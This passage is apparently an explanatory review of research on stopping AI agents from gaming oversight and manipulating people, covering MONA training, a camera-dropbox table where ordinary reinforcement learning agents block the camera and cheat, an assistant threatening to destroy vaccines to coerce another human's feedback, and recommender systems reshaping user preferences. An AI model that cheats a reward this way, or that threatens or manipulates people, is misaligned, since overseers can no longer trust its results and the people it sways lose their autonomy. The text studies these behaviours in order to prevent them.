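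An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have found it. The agent can still improve on its teacher. If approval for each action reflects how well an expert would actually do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, the researchers thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and proposed it for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

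Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with classifiers that had learned what good and bad behaviour look like:

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

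Heath took the figures for the top two rows from data released with the original work. The bottom row comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that has barely learned to push boxes has little opportunity to cheat with them, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The experiment does show that a learned overseer can leave an agent nearly useless, at least early in training. Longer training might produce the intended behaviour or bring the cheating back.

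### Making other people's answers worth preserving

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, try to give an agent a positive reason not to manipulate people. They consider two teams, each with a human and an assistant. An assistant may gain by manipulating the other team's human, because that changes what the other assistant learns to do. They propose a shared value prior, a built-in assumption that people want similar things. What the other human says without being manipulated then becomes evidence about what the assistant's own human wants.

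In their example, the assistants can produce either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. A human with preference θ, between 0 and 1, values the result at

θ × (number of type one) + (1 − θ) × (number of type two)

The mixed batch is worth 50 to everyone, and 90 vaccines of type one are worth 90θ, so making only type one is better when θ is above 5/9. The humans only say which type they prefer. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human gives in.

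Suppose the threatening assistant's own human says "type one", and the assistant considers every θ above one half equally likely. It then expects 90 of type one to be worth 67.5, which is more than the mixed batch is worth, so it has a reason to threaten the other human into agreeing.

Now suppose the assistant assumes that the two preferences differ by less than 1/18. If the other human freely says "type two", one preference is above one half and the other below it, so both lie within 1/18 of one half. The assistant's own human then has a θ below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9 and prefers the mixed batch. A threat would have hidden this, and it gains nothing if the humans agree.

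The deterrent is tiny, though. If preferences are spread evenly and the gap between the two humans is equally likely to take any value the assumption allows, the humans disagree in about 3% of cases. In those cases the assistant's team loses about 3.3 on average because of the threat, which comes to 0.09 over all cases. Almost any other benefit from manipulation would outweigh this loss. The assumption may also be false. If the true preferences were 0.8 and 0.2, the assistant would settle for the mixed batch, worth 50 to its human, when 90 of type one would have been worth 72.

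Ward, Toni and Belardinelli also note that the protection fades as the assistant becomes sure of its own human's preferences, that some threats are informative in themselves, and that the assistant may treat the other human as an "information pump" to interrogate. Ward (2022) posted an informal summary under the same title, where the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the solution looks temporary at best. Ward agreed about the problem and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption, but thought it was the right type of solution. Ward suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time.

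### Deciding which changes are acceptable

Every one of these designs leaves some influence in place, because an assistant will change the people it talks to. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain that the obvious baseline, a person's initial state, doesn't settle the question, because counting any significant change from it as harm would make a news service harmful for keeping its readers informed.

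Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking users about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them would welcome a recommender that changed their taste, and someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't might want help to stop enjoying it. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because both have the same causal structure, in which the recommender acts on the user's preferences. They make the same objection to path-specific objectives, counterfactual preferences and penalties for leaving safe shifts.

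People also care how a change comes about. A user might be glad to develop a taste for jazz by exploring it but resent being steered toward it. Ashton and Franklin think manipulation can be open, since an influence can undermine someone's autonomy even when they know how it works. On their view, telling users about a campaign isn't enough unless the users also give permission.

One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user who learns that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing mood.

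This would probably catch some unwelcome changes that the other designs miss, but the recommender would have to predict its own effect on a person, the same difficult causal estimate that a path-specific objective needs. The request for consent also comes from a system that may gain from a "yes". Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could manipulate the meta-preferences themselves and then change the preferences with the user's consent. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to shift, since a nearby burger bar changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, and they leave how much harder to future research.

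Informed and stable meta-preferences can be mistaken too. Derek, the would-be poet from the work of Carroll, Foote and their co-authors, would have agreed in advance to let his assistant make him a poet, then disliked the life. In their formal model, the same event can score well by the preferences a person has before it and badly by those they have afterwards. Asking about meta-preferences gives the earlier Derek the decision. Ashton and Franklin also allow for preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit. When the levels conflict, the designer still has to choose which one the assistant follows.
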